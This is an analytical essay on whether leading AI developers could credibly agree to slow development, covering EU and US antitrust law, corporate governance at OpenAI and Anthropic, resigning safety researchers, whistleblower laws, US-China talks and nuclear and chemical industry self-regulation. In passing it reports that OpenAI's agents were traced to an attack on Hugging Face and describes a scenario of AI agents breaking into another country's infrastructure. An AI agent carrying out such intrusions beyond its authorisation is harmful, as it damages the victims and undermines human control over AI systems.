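A pause among developers that sell worldwide would also have to comply with EU law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit production or "technical development". It allows exceptions where an agreement brings technical or economic progress and consumers get a fair share of the benefit, provided the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. A 2023 regulation favours joint research, particularly when the partners contribute complementary skills. Jointly developing safety tests fits that description much better than jointly postponing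 a model does.

European enforcers have punished companies for agreeing to limit technical progress, even when the companies did not fix prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Competition would have made the product safer in that case. In September 2026 the EU's antitrust chief argued that competition also reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Her argument is strongest for faults that customers notice and can avoid by changing supplier, and weaker for dangers that arise inside a developer before it has sold anything.

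### Whether safety talks protect the leaders

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers. Aidan Gomez, a founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". But Cohere signed the Paris call in November, so he does not seem to object to early warnings about safety.

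Critics also doubt that an exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety and security. This is a good answer to developers that say they need a waiver to exchange warnings, but it does not help those that want to slow down together, because an enforcer like Kanter would want to prevent that kind of agreement.

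Amodei has rejected the general charge that Anthropic wants regulation for its own benefit. He said in August that the company tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune, 2026). A pause that restrained only the leaders would give smaller developers time to catch up. But if no challenger was close, the leaders could profit as a cartel does from restricting output, because they could keep selling their existing models at the same price while saving the cost of training new ones.

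Joint standards could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage, especially if governments or cloud providers later require everyone to meet them. A $5 million set of tests would take 10% of the annual revenue of a developer that earns $50 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. Developers that help write the tests can also favour methods that suit their own models. Smaller companies would have less reason to object if they had a say in the tests and if the cost rose with the model's capability. Felstead supports a narrow legal protection for safety work, with conditions strict enough to stop developers from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

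## Limits set by company organisation and by developers who stay outside

An antitrust exemption would let AI developers agree to slow down, but the executives who signed the agreement might be unable to keep it. A chief executive answers to a board and investors and depends on staff, and any of them may want something different. Some developers would also refuse to sign. The simplest models of a race leave out both problems, because they have only two players and treat each as a single decision-maker.

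### Who decides inside a developer

Speaking at Davos as the head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose chief executive and board decide how much money and computing power DeepMind gets.

Meta has sent its rivals mixed messages. Two months after Zuckerberg played down the need for a slowdown, his chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, published an essay on 22 November warning that people could lose control of AI and that researchers would have to depart from the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so rivals can infer little from Wang's essay about what the company would do.

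A rival therefore has to judge more than the chief executive's sincerity. Suppose it is 90% sure that she wants to be careful, 90% sure that she will still be in charge when caution starts to hurt the company, and 80% sure that the board would then support her. If these chances are independent, the probability that her company keeps its word is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%. That is just below the 2/3 needed in the assurance game, even though the rival has little doubt about her sincerity.

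Divisions within a company can restrain a chief executive who intends to race, since staff may report what they see or refuse to help. Such divisions make the developer's promises less reliable but also harder to break in secret.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board learned that it had much less power over the company in practice than it had in law. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". OpenAI's employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Microsoft, its largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed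 him left the board.

Emmett Shear was OpenAI's interim chief executive for about three of those days. Two months earlier, he had written that if AI development was at a speed of 10, he would aim for 1 or 2. A rival that slowed down because of his appointment would have been wrong about OpenAI within days. The board was not trying to impose a slowdown, so the crisis did not directly test whether it could. But it showed that a board cannot stop the work if the people doing it can move to another company together.

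Investors later pressed OpenAI to change its structure. SoftBank could cut its $40 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI did not reorganise by the end of 2025. That October, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

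OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and the two officials obtained a promise that the Foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. This promise is firmer than a public statement because a future chief executive could not simply drop it. However, it does not cover the pace of training, and nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time.

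A stock-market listing brings in more owners to satisfy. The Los Angeles Times noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both been heading for potentially record share offerings when the executives called for a slower pace in September 2026. Anthropic, which listed in November, is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets its directors give up some profit for the company's public purpose but does not specify how much. Only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike that balance, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The directors could therefore defend a slowdown in court, but a rival could not force them to continue it.

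A chief executive who wants to bind her successors to a promise has to give someone outside the company the right to enforce it. She could sign a long-term contract with an evaluator, give an undertaking to a regulator, or support a law.

### What departing staff reveal

Employees know things about a developer's intentions that its official statements omit. Jacob Coxon, a mathematician, spent about three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* quotes his explanation that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but "believe no one else will act responsibly".

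If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff are behaving like players in an assurance game who distrust their rivals. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he said the industry sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could serve to justify pushing ahead.

Coxon left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. Giving them up is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that he was right. He still held shares in OpenAI, and he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead.

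Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, including several at OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week that February, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the public agreement of important people still at Anthropic was new. Rivals learned from this that fear of the technology inside Anthropic was probably genuine, but not what its board would do with a chance to take the lead.

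In October David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that accompany major launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that their culture mattered as well as their rules (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). Until then, rivals could take those reports as evidence of OpenAI's care, but the person who led the work on them had now called that care inadequate.

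Counting such complaints can mislead rivals, because people who leave in protest are not a representative sample and a company that tolerates dissent will produce more of it in public than one that punishes it. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes a letter in which three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues. If they were right, silence from OpenAI's staff is poor evidence that they are content.

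Employees who change jobs also carry information in private. California refuses to enforce almost all noncompete agreements, so a researcher can leave one developer and join another the next day. She must still protect her old employer's trade secrets, but she can usually tell her new colleagues whether its managers took safety rules seriously. This helps rivals judge a developer's intentions, although her knowledge of its plans soon goes out of date.

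Employees also have some influence because companies need to keep them. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that developers respond to criticism partly because they fear their staff will decide they are working for the wrong side. At OpenAI in 2023, though, staff used their influence to bring back a chief executive whom the board did not trust. Pressure from employees favours caution only if enough of them want caution more than a rise in the value of their shares.

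### What the law protects

Employees who report a danger have some legal protection, but it depends on their job, on what they report and on whom they tell.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53, since January 2026** | Staff of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers or breaches of SB 53, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company |
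| **California's general whistleblower law** | Employees in any job | Suspected breaches of law, to the authorities or to superiors |
| **The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | Employees of listed companies | Suspected fraud against shareholders, to federal authorities, Congress or superiors |
| **The EU's whistleblower directive** | Workers in the EU | Breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026, to the company or authorities, and in some cases to the public |

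SB 53 might not cover a pretraining researcher like Coxon, because his job was to make models more capable. A bigger gap is that none of the American laws in the table clearly protects an employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator such as METR or posts it on social media. Mikita Balesni believes he lost his job at OpenAI because of conversations with outside evaluators, which the company disputes.

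Private contracts can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take back shares that departing employees had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the threat after journalists reported it.

Because Anthropic is now listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect an employee who told the authorities that the prospectus had misdescribed the pretraining delay. Rivals therefore have a little more reason to believe the prospectus.

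A report to an authority does not reach rival developers directly. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports made under SB 53, without identifying details. Other developers might learn from it that several people had reported concerns, but not at which companies.

### Several rivals at once

Each extra rival makes it harder to be confident that nobody will race. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint, and that a careful developer sees an independent 0.9 probability that each rival is sincere and so will be careful. The middle column below shows its confidence that none will race.

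| Number of rivals | No rival races | At most one races |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90% | 100% |
| **2** | 81% | 99% |
| **3** | 73% | 97% |
| **4** | 66% | 95% |
| **5** | 59% | 92% |

The developer's confidence is above the threshold of 2/3 with three rivals but just below it with four, so with four the developer races even though it trusts each of them.

These figures would be too low if the rivals had the same reasons to be careful or to race. They face the same laws, read the same incident reports and hire from the same group of researchers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that something, such as a government demanding faster progress, makes all four rivals race, and that each rival's remaining chance of racing is independent of the others'. Each rival still has a 90% chance of being careful, but the chance that all four are careful rises to about 77%.

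The figures would be too high if one developer's restraint made racing more attractive to another. When three developers slow down, the fourth can win more customers and perhaps the lead. In the extreme case, each of the four has a 10% chance of racing and no two ever race together, so the chance that all are careful is only 60%.

If developers think that their rivals' sincerity has a common cause, one rival's broken promise lowers their trust in the others too.

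One possible remedy is an agreement that could survive one racer. A developer with four rivals would then have 95% confidence in it instead of 66% (right-hand column of the table). Whether the agreement could survive depends on what the racer is able to do.

### When a partial agreement still helps

If leading developers with a four-month lead halved their speed, outsiders at full speed would catch up in eight months, as calculated earlier. The table below adds cases with slower outsiders, whose speed is given as a share of the leaders' full speed. The delay is how much later the most advanced models reach a given level than they would have in a race.

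| Outsiders' speed | Time until they catch up | Delay by then |
|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 8 months | 4 months |
| **75%** | 16 months | 8 months |
| **60%** | 40 months | 20 months |
| **50% or less** | Never | Keeps growing |

If outsiders keep developing at full speed, the leaders can gain no more delay than the length of their lead, however sharply they slow down. With a four-month lead, even a complete stop would gain only four months, though it would gain them sooner. A partial agreement therefore gains much more time if outsiders slow down when they have nobody to follow.

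Developers who stay outside an agreement would probably slow down if the leaders did, though it is hard to say by how much. A developer that is behind can see which methods have worked, and it can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, but that gap shows how fast followers move behind a leader at full speed, not how fast they would move at the front.

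How much harm a developer who stays outside can do also depends on the kind of danger. If each of five developers has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by accident, the total chance is about 4.9%. If four of them halve their own risk, it falls to about 3.0%, even if the fifth does nothing. But a criminal who wants help with a weapon needs only one careless developer. Careful developers cannot make up for an open-weight model that offers such help, because its developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

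A partial agreement is therefore most useful for preventing accidents inside the leading companies, and for a short slowdown with a specific purpose, such as finishing a security system. It becomes dangerous if members keep to it after a less careful outsider has caught up. They could reduce that risk by agreeing to return to full speed while they still had, say, a month's lead. If outsiders were working at full speed, the delay would then be three months instead of four.

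### Washington and Beijing

Chinese developers are the outsiders that American executives mention most often, and an American agreement cannot bind them. In late September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes their statements, which are nearly identical and do not provide for limits on development.

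Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the planned channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to report to each other, and find technical staff to run the channel.

Such a channel would matter most in the first hours, when neither government knew whether it faced an accident or an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if one country's AI agents broke into the other's infrastructure, it is unclear how the first country would convince the second that it had not sent them. OpenAI did not trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents until four days after the victim disclosed it.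 During such a delay, even an honest government would be unable to reassure the other.

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's state media reported more generally that Xi had called for AI to remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but neither government appears to have published any results by early December.

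The US government has meanwhile refused to slow AI development. VOA quoted Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. But Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he also said both he and Xi wanted regulations. A government's intentions can be as hard to judge as those of a divided company, and its leaders may also change before an agreement ends.

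American chip policy also affects both kinds of agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. If this slows Chinese developers, American ones could slow down for longer without losing their lead. But China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and controls that China sees as hostile make a joint agreement less likely.

Experts quoted in the news reports expect little more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most current relations allow, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He added that Trump found it easier to approve any talks because he was confident in the American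 lead.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into doing so. It also points out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so the two sides may disagree about who is ahead. If the paper is right about China, American developers that refuse to slow down because of Chinese competition may help create the race they fear. But China's intentions could change, and outsiders might not notice for some time.

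### What two other industries did

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves without knowing which members were sincere. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections or fixed penalties.

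In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested how Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, affected pollution. They used government records from 1987 to 1996 for about 3,600 facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies. Members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did. The programme probably let careless companies share the reputation of careful ones, and a developer seeking to exploit a voluntary agreement on AI would want the same benefit.

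Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had more mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxic air pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside it. But in a companion study, they found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two thirds. An accident can destroy a company's own plant, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. AI developers might likewise keep promises that protect their own systems and neglect those that mainly protect other people.

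American nuclear operators went further after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Later that year they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Its teams, which include staff from other operators, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO keeps its ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, and the plants' mutual insurer uses them in setting premiums.

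Nuclear plant operators also share the cost of one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance of $500 million, every operator can owe up to about $158 million for each reactor it runs. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. It therefore has a strong reason to want its competitors inspected and to tell them what it knows.

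INPO's head told a government commission in 2010 that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to none. INPO was not solely responsible for this improvement, because the government regulator tightened its rules over the same period. INPO also relied on that regulator. For years it had pressed the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, without success. In 1987 the regulator closed the plant after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sent a severe assessment to the owner's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

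AI developers lack several of these advantages. In 1979 most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions, so an inspector from another company usually didn't work for a competitor. Operators also couldn't opt out of the shared liability, because they needed a government licence to run a reactor. AI developers could set up a similar fund by contract, with each paying part of the damage after any member's accident. But the most careless developers would have little reason to join unless governments, cloud providers or large customers required it.
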